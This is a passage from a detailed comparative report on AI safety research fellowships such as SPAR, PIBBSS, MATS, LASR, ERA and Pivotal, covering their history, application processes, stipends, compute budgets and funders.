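The Oxford student group behind LASR Labs also helped inspire SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Beginners in SPAR work with a mentor and a team for three months, but remotely, part-time and without pay. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and economics, pays its fellows and brings them together. It differs from MATS mainly in whom it recruits, though it has also let a few fellows work without a mentor.

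### From student groups to Kairos

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) ran its first round of SPAR in the spring of 2023. Its organizers took the name and much of their planning material from an almost identically named program run by Stanford AI Alignment, another student group. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) acknowledges this and the Oxford influence. This is unusually clear evidence of copying, but the organizers copied other students rather than MATS.

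BASIS wanted to give students something to do after an introductory course. Many university groups taught such courses, but those that also tried to run research projects had too few organizers and mentors, so BASIS hoped that one program could serve several universities. It also thought MATS set a very high bar for mentors, and that graduate students and MATS scholars could supervise undergraduates well enough. Four of the 12 supervisors that spring listed MATS as an affiliation, so MATS supplied mentors to SPAR even though it wasn't the program's model. The other supervisors included researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

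The organizers started work only about a month before the semester. One of them had expected three to five projects, but they got about a dozen, and one person ended up doing most of the work. The Oxford organizers had helped assign tasks within their projects, whereas BASIS mostly left its supervisors alone and so had little chance to notice when a project was going wrong. BASIS also didn't apply for funding, partly because similar student programs had failed to get any. SPAR was probably unpaid at first because of these circumstances, rather than because anyone thought an unpaid program was the best design.

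Student groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Georgia Tech ran SPAR together that autumn, with 18 projects in the first of two waves. By the summer of 2024, according to SPAR (2024), a small team outside the universities had taken over and was recruiting well beyond students. That October, Kairos (2024) announced that it was SPAR's new home. Kairos is a nonprofit that also supports the organizers of university AI safety groups.

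### From the project list to Demo Day

A SPAR round begins with mentors proposing projects. For the spring 2026 round, they had from November 5 to December 5 to propose projects that a team could complete in three months, and they had to explain clearly how the research would help prevent a catastrophe. SPAR usually expects mentors to have at least as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, and it accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances.

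Applicants then had about four weeks to look through the list and apply to as many projects as they liked. They filled in a general form and answered any questions the mentors had set. Mentors decide whom to interview and how many people to take, and can turn everyone down. MATS has moved toward central screening, so SPAR's selection process is now closer to that of the original "mentor-centered" MATS than the current MATS process is.

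An applicant who blogs as yeedrag spent eight hours applying to five SPAR projects in the autumn 2025 round and had two half-hour interviews. Yeedrag's application to MATS took 22 hours. SPAR rejected yeedrag from all five projects. Both interviewers were surprised and got in touch, and it turned out there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. Kairos corrected the mistake.

SPAR's spring 2026 research period ran from February 16 to May 16. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week, and mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising them. SPAR requires regular written reports, and projects can apply for up to $30,000 for compute and other research expenses. According to an older SPAR guide, participants can expect a weekly team meeting and a mentor meeting every week or two.

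At the end, teams present posters and short talks at Demo Day, an online conference. SPAR says researchers from METR, MATS, Constellation and Redwood attend, so participants can meet possible employers and the staff of more selective programs. Many teams keep working afterward without a formal extension.

SPAR also says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints (papers released before peer review). Kairos has counted more than 50 publications from over 800 people. At about four people per project, that would be roughly 200 projects, which suggests a much lower rate. Both claims could still be true, because some projects were probably unfinished and Kairos may not have counted preprints.

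### More places and longer odds

SPAR grew from 38 participants in spring 2023 to 309 in autumn 2025, when they came from 55 countries and worked on 80 projects. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS described SPAR as about three times the size of a MATS cohort. He thought a remote, part-time program that paid no stipends was easier to grow.

In the spring of 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects without lowering its standards for mentors. About 58 were on alignment, evaluations and control, and about 45 were on policy and governance. SPAR also offered 11 projects on biosecurity, a new subject for the program, and six on the welfare of AI systems. Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 people in the following round.

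Applications have grown faster than places. In the first Berkeley round, mentors accepted 38 of 96 applicants, or 40%. By autumn 2025 the rate was around 18%, according to yeedrag. A year later SPAR received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months before. If each came from a different person and SPAR accepted 600 of them, the rate would be 10%. But Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, so the odds for a well-qualified person have probably fallen less.

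Applicants who tried for more projects did better. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the chance of getting into any project in the autumn of 2025:

| Projects applied to | Chance of a place |
|---|---:|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

SPAR recommends applying to several projects because each mentor judges applications independently. The advice is reasonable, but later applications seem to help less than the first ones. If every application had an equal and independent chance, the 13% success rate for people who made one or two would imply about 31% for people who made four. The actual rate for people who made three to five was 20%. Mentors probably agree partly about who is strong, and people may apply first to the projects that suit them best. The choice of project also matters, since the most popular one received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

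### Reach and intensity

A SPAR participant works between 65 and 260 hours over 13 weeks, while a MATS fellow works about 480 hours over 12 weeks. If the 309 SPAR participants in the autumn of 2025 averaged 12.5 hours a week, the middle of the permitted range, they did about 50,000 hours of research together, roughly as much as 100 full-time fellows would do. Spreading that work over three times as many people helps identify who is good at research, but makes it harder for any one participant to finish something difficult.

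They may get as much supervision as MATS fellows. A mentor with a team of four and 2 to 10 hours a week can give each person between 30 minutes and two and a half hours, while MATS planned for one or two hours. However, the mentors are often more junior, and participants miss the conversations with other fellows and researchers that they would have in a shared office. The *Roadmap* warns applicants that in an online program they will mostly talk to their own mentor and team.

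SPAR is remote and part-time, so people can take part without leaving a job or degree, getting a visa or moving to an expensive city. The *Roadmap* recommends SPAR as the default entry point, and suggests that people may need several part-time programs before they are ready for one like MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants have significantly less research impact on average than MATS fellows. He may well be right, but this wouldn't show the remote format is worse, because SPAR accepts less experienced people and asks for less of their time.

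SPAR has also been cheap to run. In January 2026 Kairos had only three staff, who also ran its support for university groups. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its work for two years, and it plans to spend more on things such as compute. It also plans to hire research managers, a feature of the MATS template that SPAR had grown without, to help newer mentors. The managers would also help SPAR catch the kind of failing projects that BASIS missed.

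Cambridge has a similar program called MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students). It is also unpaid and mostly online, but participants start by spending time together in Cambridge. The *Roadmap* gives the length of this stay as one week and yeedrag gives it as two, so it may have changed. Meeting in person helps participants make some of the contacts that SPAR can't easily provide. MARS selects people with a general application before asking them about particular projects. This saves rejected applicants some work, but yeedrag reached the second stage and found that none of the projects appealed.

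### Where PIBBSS came from

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. Its founders thought that people who study brains, evolution, ecosystems or institutions already know a lot about complex and intelligent behavior, and that some of that knowledge might apply to AI. Alignment researchers seldom have time to learn a second field properly, and experts in those fields have little reason to learn about alignment, so the fellowship pays them to work together.

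For the first round, alignment researchers proposed comparisons between AI and other fields that they wanted help with. One proposal drew on the pattern that ecosystems with plenty of energy, such as rainforests, tend to have many specialized species, while those with little energy have fewer species, some of them more versatile at finding food. An ecologist could check how general this pattern is and whether it suggests that cheap computing power will favor many specialized AI systems over a few general ones. The organizers hoped that an expert in the other field would notice if a comparison was too shallow to be useful.

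The first PIBBSS fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows could work from anywhere or use a shared office in Prague, and they attended retreats near Oxford and Prague. PIBBSS paid them $3,000 a month and ran a six-week reading group on AI risk beforehand.

PIBBSS started at about the same time as MATS. Its original application deadline was January 16, 2022, when MATS had tried only a part-time program with one mentor. PIBBSS fellows began their research more than a month before the first full-time MATS scholars began theirs in Berkeley, so the PIBBSS organizers can't have copied the full-time MATS program.

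*Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* lists SERI, where MATS began, as a partner. The other partners were the Swiss initiative that became Pivotal and a research center at Charles University in Prague. The Long-Term Future Fund provided a grant. PIBBSS and MATS probably drew on the same experience of running summer programs, and people at SERI may have discussed both.

### What worked in 2023 and what didn't

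After the first round, the organizers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. They were most disappointed that fellows hadn't written up enough of it for other people to use. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached other alignment researchers sooner. They also thought they had taught too little machine learning and attracted too few people from subjects such as law and political theory.

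*Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes how PIBBSS changed its program for the second round, in the summer of 2023. Fellows worked remotely for the first half, then spent six weeks together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided housing and an office. At the start, middle and end of the program, they submitted reports on their goals, their progress, how the work might reduce the risks from AI and how the project might fail. The round ended with a public symposium with about 170 visitors.

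The organizers thought all three changes had worked. The reports and symposium resemble the research plans and closing talks that MATS used that summer. PIBBSS may have known what MATS was doing, but it also had its own reason to add the reports and symposium, since the first round had produced too little writing.

PIBBSS accepted 18 fellows in 2023 and found 11 mentors. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A few fellows had no mentor. The organizers allowed this only when they were excited about the project and had evidence that the person could work independently. They thought it had gone well. The typical fellow was finishing a PhD or had recently completed one, and fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than the first cohort. One mentor reported receiving pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week while giving very little guidance. PIBBSS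 chose which comments to publish, but experienced researchers plausibly need less supervision even in a new field, so recruiting them might be another way around the shortage of mentors.

The fellows still needed a lot of staff support. Running the program for 18 fellows took the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs, far more staff time per person than SPAR could have given its participants.

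PIBBSS did less well with social systems, the second half of its original subject. Most of the 2023 projects drew on the natural sciences or philosophy, and the organizers said they had made more progress with people in neuroscience, evolutionary theory and similar fields. But one of the successes they highlighted was a paper by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on using liability to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. He proposed making developers pay for harm even when they had not been careless, with punitive damages to account for disasters too large to insure against.

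### New ideas and publishable results

*Why I funded PIBBSS*, apparently by someone involved in running MATS, gives Weil's proposal as one of three examples of what the program can produce. Another is Martín Soto's work in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Soto looked for a decision procedure with several desirable properties and found one with many of them but not some important ones. He also worked out which properties conflict. Such a result may be useful to other theorists, but it is harder to present as a success than an experiment in which a new method beats an old one.

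Ideas from other fields can also fail. One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience don't transfer directly to interpretability, and that some may be useless there. That is useful to know, but three months is a short time to learn about AI safety, try an unfamiliar approach and produce something to publish. A fellow who joins an established research agenda at MATS can start from its existing methods and open questions.

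PIBBSS has since moved somewhat closer to the usual kind of AI safety research. In 2024, fellows worked at LISA, the London office that MATS and LASR also use. They were more senior than the 2023 cohort, and more of them worked with current machine learning systems and produced research nearly ready to publish. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10, according to PIBBSS. The organizers also saw a need for a closer-knit cohort and more support after the program ended. Because the fellows' experience, the office and the choice of projects all changed together, it is hard to tell which of them improved the output.

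The summer 2026 round also took place in London. PIBBSS (2026) then announced its first winter round, which will bring about 20 fellows to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS now develops projects and finds mentors during the interviews, so applicants don't need their own proposals. The stipend is still $3,000 a month, with housing and workday meals. At about $690 a week, it is less than half of what MATS will pay that winter, even though PIBBSS mainly recruits people who have a PhD or are close to finishing one.

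## What was copied and what varied

The table gives the latest advertised terms of ten programs that are similar enough to compare: MATS, the eight programs compared with it so far, and the older GovAI fellowship in London. Most of these terms are for rounds that start between September 2026 and January 2027. A dash means there is no clear published figure or rule.

| Program | First round | Length | Place | Cohort size | Pay | Compute | Individual or team | Mentor matching | Research manager | Extension | Expected output |
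|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2021 | 12 weeks | Berkeley, London | About 100 | $19,200 | Up to $16,000 a month | Mostly individual | Applicants and streams rank each other | Weekly | 6–12 months | Research plan, symposium talk |
| Astra | 2024 | 5 months | Berkeley | About 20 in 2024 | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month (empirical) | Mostly individual | Hosts pitch projects or set tests | Weekly | — | Research project |
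| Anthropic | 2025 | 4 months | Berkeley, London, remote | 32 in autumn 2025 | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Often pairs | Mentors pitch, fellows choose | — | Possible | Paper or other public work |
| OpenAI | 2026 | 5 months | Berkeley, remote | — | $3,850 a week | Up to $15,000 a month | — | — | — | — | Paper, benchmark or dataset |
| LASR | 2023 | 13 weeks | London | 15–20 in 2024 | £15,000 | — | Teams of 3–4 | Staff form teams after week 0 | Staff manage projects | — | Paper |
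| ERA | 2021 | 10 weeks | Cambridge | 30–35 | £10,000 | — | Individual, teams optional | Staff find a mentor after acceptance | Yes | 6 months or more for top fellows | Written work, symposium talk |
| Pivotal | 2021 | 9 weeks | London | About 25 | £6,000 or £8,000 | £2,500 or more | Mostly individual | Applicants choose mentors | Weekly | Up to 6 months | Paper or policy brief |
| SPAR | 2023 | 3 months, part-time | Remote | 309 in autumn 2025 | None | Up to $30,000 a project | Teams | Applicants choose projects | Planned | — | Poster and talk |
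| PIBBSS | 2022 | About 3 months | Cape Town | About 20 | $3,000 a month | — | Mostly individual | During interviews | Staff support | — | Reports and talk in 2023 |
| GovAI | By 2019 | 12 weeks | London | — | £12,000 | — | Individual | Staff pair fellow and supervisor | — | — | Independent research |

The MATS cohort size is an estimate based on Ryan Kidd's remark that SPAR was about three times as large. Anthropic's cohort size comes from the *Roadmap*, which lists 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications. Anthropic has now had over 200 fellows in total, so its later cohorts were probably larger. GovAI's pay figure comes from *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)* on the listing site After School Africa, and OpenAI's comes from Exame.

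Terms like these go out of date quickly. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a MATS stipend of $1,250 a week next to the winter 2027 cohort, although MATS had already raised that cohort's stipend to $1,600.

### What the stipends are worth per week

Some programs quote pay by the week, others by the month or for the whole round. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives $19,200 for 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week. The figures below use an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and treat a month as one-twelfth of a 52-week year.

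| Program | Pay per week | In dollars | Housing |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic, in the US | $3,850 | $3,850 | None advertised |
| OpenAI | $3,850 | $3,850 | None advertised |
| Anthropic, in Britain | £2,310 | $3,000 | None advertised |
| Astra | $1,940 | $1,940 | None advertised |
| MATS | $1,600 | $1,600 | Provided |
| LASR | £1,154 | $1,500 | From stipend |
| ERA | £1,000 | $1,300 | From stipend |
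| GovAI | £1,000 | $1,300 | — |
| Pivotal, Senior Fellow | £889 | $1,160 | £2,000 contribution |
| Pivotal, Fellow | £667 | $870 | £2,000 contribution |
| PIBBSS | $690 | $690 | Provided |
| SPAR | None | None | Not needed |

The length of a "month" can also vary between stipend figures. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* gives the stipend as $6,400 a month, which matches MATS's weekly rate only if a month has four weeks. If Constellation also used four-week months, Astra's pay would be $2,100 a week instead of $1,940.

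Housing makes a bigger difference. MATS fellows get a private room, travel and most weekday meals, according to *Applying to MATS*. An Astra fellow gets about $340 a week more than a MATS fellow, or roughly $1,470 a month, but has to pay rent. Anyone who would pay more than that for a room in Berkeley would have more money left at MATS. In London, a Pivotal Senior Fellow seems to earn £265 a week less than a LASR participant. But Pivotal also offers £2,000 towards housing to fellows who don't already live in London (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). This adds £222 a week and reduces the gap to £43.

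Raw pay figures can be misleading, as ERA's show. For winter 2026, Opportunity Desk (2025) listed a salary of £34,125 a year, pro rata, or £656 a week, plus free accommodation. For winter 2027, ERA offers £1,000 a week. The weekly figure is 52% higher, but according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now includes a portion for housing, and fellows must find their own. They will be better off only if they pay less than £344 a week for a room, or about £1,490 a month.

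The PIBBSS stipend is low, but most things also cost less in Cape Town than in Berkeley. Anthropic pays its fellows in Britain about 22% less than its American ones at this exchange rate. Taxes add some uncertainty. For example, MATS treats its stipend as a private grant, and fellows may owe tax on it depending on the country they live in.

None of these adjustments comes close to explaining why the companies pay so much more. In the United States, Anthropic pays people who may be new to the field the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, which is within the range of $155,000 to $285,000 that Larkin gives for independent researchers in the MATS residency.

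Compute budgets seem to vary even more than pay among the nonprofit programs. A MATS fellow in a technical track can spend up to $4,000 a week on compute. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) offered Pivotal fellows £2,500 or more for the whole program, or about $360 a week. The real gap may be much smaller than elevenfold, because the MATS figure is a maximum and Pivotal's is a minimum. A fellow writing about export controls may need little compute, but one training models could attempt quite different experiments on the two budgets.

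MATS and LASR both raised their stipends for rounds that start in January 2027, MATS by 28% and LASR by 36%. They recruit some of the same people for the same months, so each has a reason to keep up with the other's stipend.

### Features nearly all the programs share, and features that vary

In all ten programs, participants join a cohort, have a mentor or supervisor, and do research they are supposed to finish or present. All except SPAR also pay a stipend and offer a shared office, although Anthropic and OpenAI let fellows work remotely. These similarities are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, because a program without a mentor or a research project would not count as a mentored research fellowship and so would not be in the table.

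Length is more informative, because a fellowship could last a year. Seven of the ten programs run for nine to about 13 weeks, and the three connected with Constellation last four or five months. But people can stay longer than the advertised length. A MATS fellow who gets the longest extension spends about 15 months in the program, while a LASR participant usually leaves after 13 weeks.

Research managers and extensions are common but not universal. MATS, Astra, ERA and Pivotal have research managers. Staff at LASR and PIBBSS do some of the same work, and SPAR plans to hire managers. MATS, ERA and Pivotal offer extensions, and Anthropic mentions the possibility of one. The programs could work without either feature, as GovAI's fellowship apparently has for years, so the spread of these two features is better evidence of influence than the fact that every program has mentors.

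The same job title can cover different work, though. ERA's research managers choose each fellow's mentor, whereas those at MATS work with a mentor the fellow already has. ERA's managers are also active researchers who give feedback on the research itself where they know the subject, and many have mentored ERA fellows or may do so later. In 2024, MATS mentors asked for managers with more research experience, so ERA's version of the job may avoid a weakness of the early MATS version.

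The programs differ most in how fellows get a mentor and a topic. At MATS, Pivotal and SPAR, applicants choose the mentors or projects they want before they are accepted. MATS then has applicants rank streams and each stream's mentors rank applicants. It uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer, so nobody holds several offers while other applicants wait.

ERA still accepts people first and finds their mentors afterwards. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager decides. GovAI also starts with the fellow, who does independent research on a topic of their choice, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. This approach suits people with an unusual idea that might not be on any mentor's list. Applicants who have no particular idea, or who mainly want to work with a certain researcher, are probably better off applying to a mentor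 directly.

The programs also differ on teamwork. LASR and SPAR put people into teams, while most MATS fellows work on their own projects. ERA assesses applicants individually but will try to connect accepted fellows who want to work together. Anthropic has no stated rule, but it credits at least two fellows on three of the past projects it lists.

The expected output depends partly on the subject. LASR expects an academic paper from every team. ERA accepts a policy brief, a technical report, working code or a strategy for founding an organization, along with a talk at its symposium. A paper may not be the most useful result for someone who wants to advise a government, so a governance program has good reason to be more flexible.

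### Which program had each feature first

The earliest known dates for some optional features are clear enough to show which program used them first, though a program may have tried a feature earlier without announcing it.

| Feature | First | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to a particular mentor or project | MATS, 2022 | SPAR, 2023; Pivotal, 2025 |
| Extension | MATS, after summer 2022 | Pivotal, 2025; Astra, spring 2026; ERA, by August 2026 |
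| Research managers | ERA, summer 2023 | MATS, autumn 2023; Pivotal, 2024; Astra, by 2026 |
| Standard coding test | MATS, winter 2023–24 | Astra and LASR, by early 2026 |

MATS was first with three of the four. Pivotal's change to its matching process has the clearest date. In *Applications Open*, Häberli and Tilman (2025) announced a "mentor-first approach" for summer 2025, about a year after Pivotal moved into the London office where MATS scholars worked.

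ERA had research managers only a few months before MATS did, and MATS already had confidential coaches that summer. Whether ERA was first depends on whether those coaches count as research managers.

MATS had an extension almost three years before any of the other programs, and not all of them kept theirs as a separate stage. Constellation seems to have merged Astra's extension into the main program when it moved to a single five-month round.

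ERA describes its extensions in two ways. It offers its best fellows funded positions of six months or more as "Research Scholars", according to its *About the Fellowship* and Reuben (2026), *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*. But in its answers to applicants' questions, ERA mentions only short-term extensions in select cases. These may be two separate schemes. Either way, an extension is less certain for a new fellow at ERA than at Pivotal or MATS, which accepts about 80% of those who apply for one.

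### How the programs choose people

Yeedrag, the SPAR and MATS applicant, also applied to Astra, ERA and LASR for early 2026 and published the hours spent on each application. The table combines that account with the programs' own descriptions. The Astra row covers its empirical stream.

| Program | Questions for a mentor or project | Coding test | Work test | References | Yeedrag's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
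| MATS | Yes | Yes | From some mentors | Two | 22 |
| Astra | No | Yes, same score as MATS | Yes | Two, shared with MATS | 15.5 |
| SPAR | Yes | No | No | None | 9 |
| LASR | No | Yes | No | None | 4 |
| ERA | No | No | No | Two, for finalists | 3.5 |
| Pivotal | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | — |
| Anthropic | — | Technical assessments | Research discussion | Yes | — |

The five applications took yeedrag 54 hours, excluding two hours for Astra's coding test, which yeedrag had already taken for MATS. Questions from individual mentors took the most time. At MATS, they took 13 of the 22 hours, while the general application took four. Letting mentors choose their own fellows therefore requires a lot of time from applicants, most of which does not lead to a place.

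ERA relies more on its own interviewers. After a two-hour written application, yeedrag recorded answers to prompts, with 30 seconds to think about each and five minutes to respond. The final round was an hour-long live interview with difficult, abstract questions about AI safety. ERA wants to see how applicants reason and whether they recognize the limits of their knowledge, which an interviewer can test with follow-up questions. Yeedrag's interviewer was Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He is also on Constellation's list of Astra mentors, so one person can influence admissions to both programs.

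MATS and LASR both use tests from CodeSignal, which sells programming tests to employers, but the two tests measure different things. On the MATS test, applicants extend and reorganize existing code, and yeedrag reported that the average score is about 540 out of 600. With an average that high, the test can identify people who struggle with programming but does little to separate good programmers from very good ones. Yeedrag scored 600 and didn't get a place, and knew of people who got in with 480. LASR's test covers the basics of machine learning as well as coding, and yeedrag had to guess many of the answers but still scored 544.

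MATS forbids applicants to use language models on their applications unless a particular test allows it, and it monitors for violations. But applicants take the MATS test without supervision, so it is easy to cheat on. This is another reason for mentors not to give the score much weight.

Work tests are closer to the job. Constellation gave yeedrag a research topic and five hours to come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Written tests from Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which were hosting Astra fellows, took another seven hours. At MATS, a mentor whom yeedrag hadn't applied to asked for a research proposal. These tests probably reveal more about research ability than a coding score does, but someone has to read the results, so the programs can only give them to people who have passed an earlier stage.

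References also create work for people outside the programs. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions so they don't have to write a letter. ERA contacts referees only after it has chosen its finalists. OpenAI also asks for reference contacts, while LASR, SPAR and PIBBSS don't require references, according to yeedrag.

MATS and Astra share references. Yeedrag, who applied to both, needed two references for each program and could use the same two, along with the same coding score. Sharing references requires an agreement between the programs, whereas each could have decided independently to ask for them. The arrangement saves applicants and referees time, but one lukewarm referee can hurt an applicant's chances at both programs.

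One account is enough to show that this arrangement existed in that round and roughly what each stage involved. Some of its details also match what ERA tells applicants, including the two hours for the written form and the roughly 20% who reach the first interview. It can't show how much weight the programs give to references or how long a typical application takes. Yeedrag chose how many streams to apply to and reused polished answers from the MATS application elsewhere, so the hours depended partly on the number of streams and the order of the applications.

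The outcomes are even harder to interpret. Astra and ERA both offered yeedrag a place and MATS didn't. The programs may look for different things, but a different MATS mentor might also have said yes. Yeedrag was also an unusually successful applicant. Someone rejected by every program at the first stage would have spent far less time applying and seen hardly any of these tests.

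## Whether funders, imitation or shared constraints explain the likeness

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded at least six of the eight nonprofit programs in the comparison: MATS, Astra, LASR, ERA, Pivotal and SPAR. It could have made the programs alike by insisting on one design, or it could have funded programs that were already alike.

### Who paid for the programs

Open Philanthropy was paying for summer research fellowships before MATS existed. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $210,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2021 for stipends at SERI's summer fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* records another $400,000 in June 2022 to match promising students with mentors.

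Between those two grants, Open Philanthropy paid for the first MATS round. Most of its early money for MATS went to two partners, BERI and AI Safety Support. Some went to Conjecture for the London extension, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a second grant to the company. From June 2024, grants went directly to MATS Research, the program's own charity. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner organization, records these in *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* and *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*.

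The Long-Term Future Fund also supported MATS's summer 2022 program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a grant to MATS from Jaan Tallinn, who relies on a panel of outside evaluators.

| Date | Amount | Paid to | Purpose | Recorded by |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First round | Good Ventures |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
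| June 2022 | $316,000 | SERI MATS | Eight-week program | Long-Term Future Fund |
| After April 2022 | $457,380 | Conjecture | London extension | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | Conjecture | Support for MATS | Open Philanthropy |
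| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Winter 2023–24 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | Support for MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS Research | Sixth and seventh cohorts | Good Ventures |
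| December 2024 | $660,000 | MATS Research | Research costs | Good Ventures |
| March 2025 | $2,321,550 | MATS Research | Project extensions | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | $289,000 | MATS Research | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The entries for May and June 2024 may overlap, because each describes a pair of grants that followed the one from November 2023. Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS totaled about $14.3 million by March 2025 if the entries overlap, and about $16.6 million if they don't. The two grants from other funders add up to $605,000, so MATS depended heavily on one donor.

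Open Philanthropy's support for each cohort fell sharply in 2023. Excluding the money for Conjecture, it gave about $3.6 million for the third cohort, $1.7 million for the fourth and $0.7 million for the fifth. The number of scholars barely changed, at 58, 60 and 63. MATS may have had savings or other donors, but it was short of money for both later cohorts. It rationed places among the mentors and then cut the stipend. It kept its mentors, office and symposium, and extended the full-time research from eight weeks to ten. The shortage therefore affected how many people MATS took and what it paid them much more than how it trained them.

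Among the other hosts, Constellation received the most before 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* and *Constellation General Support* each record about $3 million, and Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* lists $16.75 million for work that included residencies and fellowships. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records separate support for the Astra fellows. The most recent known grant to ERA, listed in Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, paid for two fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance.

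| Program or host | Date | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---:|---|
| SERI summer fellowship | March 2021 | $210,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI summer fellowship | June 2022 | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| CHERI (now Pivotal) | May and July 2021 | $45,158 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| CHERI (now Pivotal) | — | $286,500 | Open Philanthropy |
| Pivotal | For summer 2024 | About $396,000 | Open Philanthropy |
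| CERI (now ERA) | March 2022 | $509,543 | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | — | £661,720 | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | 2025 | About $2,344,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Hub (now LASR) | After September 2022 | About $47,359 | Open Philanthropy |
| LASR | — | About $288,732 | Open Philanthropy |
| Constellation | June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Constellation | After June 2023 | $3,200,000 | Open Philanthropy |
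| Constellation | June 2024 | $16,750,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Astra fellows | By July 2024 | $617,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Kairos (SPAR and other work) | 2026 | $50 million over two years | Coefficient Giving |
| PIBBSS | 2025 | $1,014,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| GovAI | 2025 | $756,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Safety Camp | 2025 | $200,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

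LASR's funding limited what it could pay participants. If the $47,359 (£37,359) grant for AI Safety Hub was for the unpaid round of 2023, it came to about £1,700 for each of the 22 participants, far too little for a living stipend. The later grant of £230,010 would have covered stipends of £11,000 for 20 people, with £10,010 left over. But LASR already had its teams and shared supervisors when it could pay nobody, and it kept them afterward.

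The Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices also count against the idea that funders all rewarded the MATS design, because its evaluators were willing to back a program that had changed the format. In 2025 the fund recommended three and a half times as much for that program, PIBBSS, as for MATS. Nearly all the support for PIBBSS came from one of three panels of evaluators, while a different panel chose MATS. Of the PIBBSS money, $994,000 was a promise to match donations from others, so only $20,000 was guaranteed. MATS may also have needed less help, given its other funding.

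### What the funders asked for

Open Philanthropy gave applicants a lot of freedom in its calls for proposals. In one early call, apparently from 2021, it sought programs for young people who might develop skills useful for improving the long-term future, or programs that shared good content on the subject (Open Philanthropy). A reading group or summer camp could have qualified as easily as a research fellowship.

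In August 2024, Rose and Bergal replaced that call with a more detailed one, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. "Capacity-building" is the funder's term for field-building, or increasing the number and skill of people in a field. They invited proposals for fellowships, internships, residencies, visitor programs, courses and bootcamps, as well as events, groups and media. Their three examples of training programs they had funded were MATS, BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's bootcamps.

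They also described three training programs they might want to fund: a summer research fellowship combining technical and policy questions, a two-week interpretability bootcamp and an online course in information security. Only the fellowship sounds like MATS, and even there they didn't specify mentors, a stipend or an office. They were still interested in new programs for technical alignment research, but thought other subjects, such as information security, might be relatively neglected.

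The current version of the call, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is almost the same. It now describes ML4Good's bootcamps as "around the world" instead of in Europe, and applicants can expect a decision within three months instead of eight weeks. It still lists MATS as an example, not a requirement. All the nonprofit programs in the comparison had already held at least one round by August 2024, so the praise for MATS in this call can't explain how they began.

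Open Philanthropy's separate *Request for proposals* on AI governance was just as flexible about training. Applicants needed either a strong record of relevant work or a convincing case that the program would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its examples included GovAI's summer and winter fellowships, the Talos fellowship, Constellation's visitor program and BlueDot's governance course, which differ in length, teaching and the experience they require.

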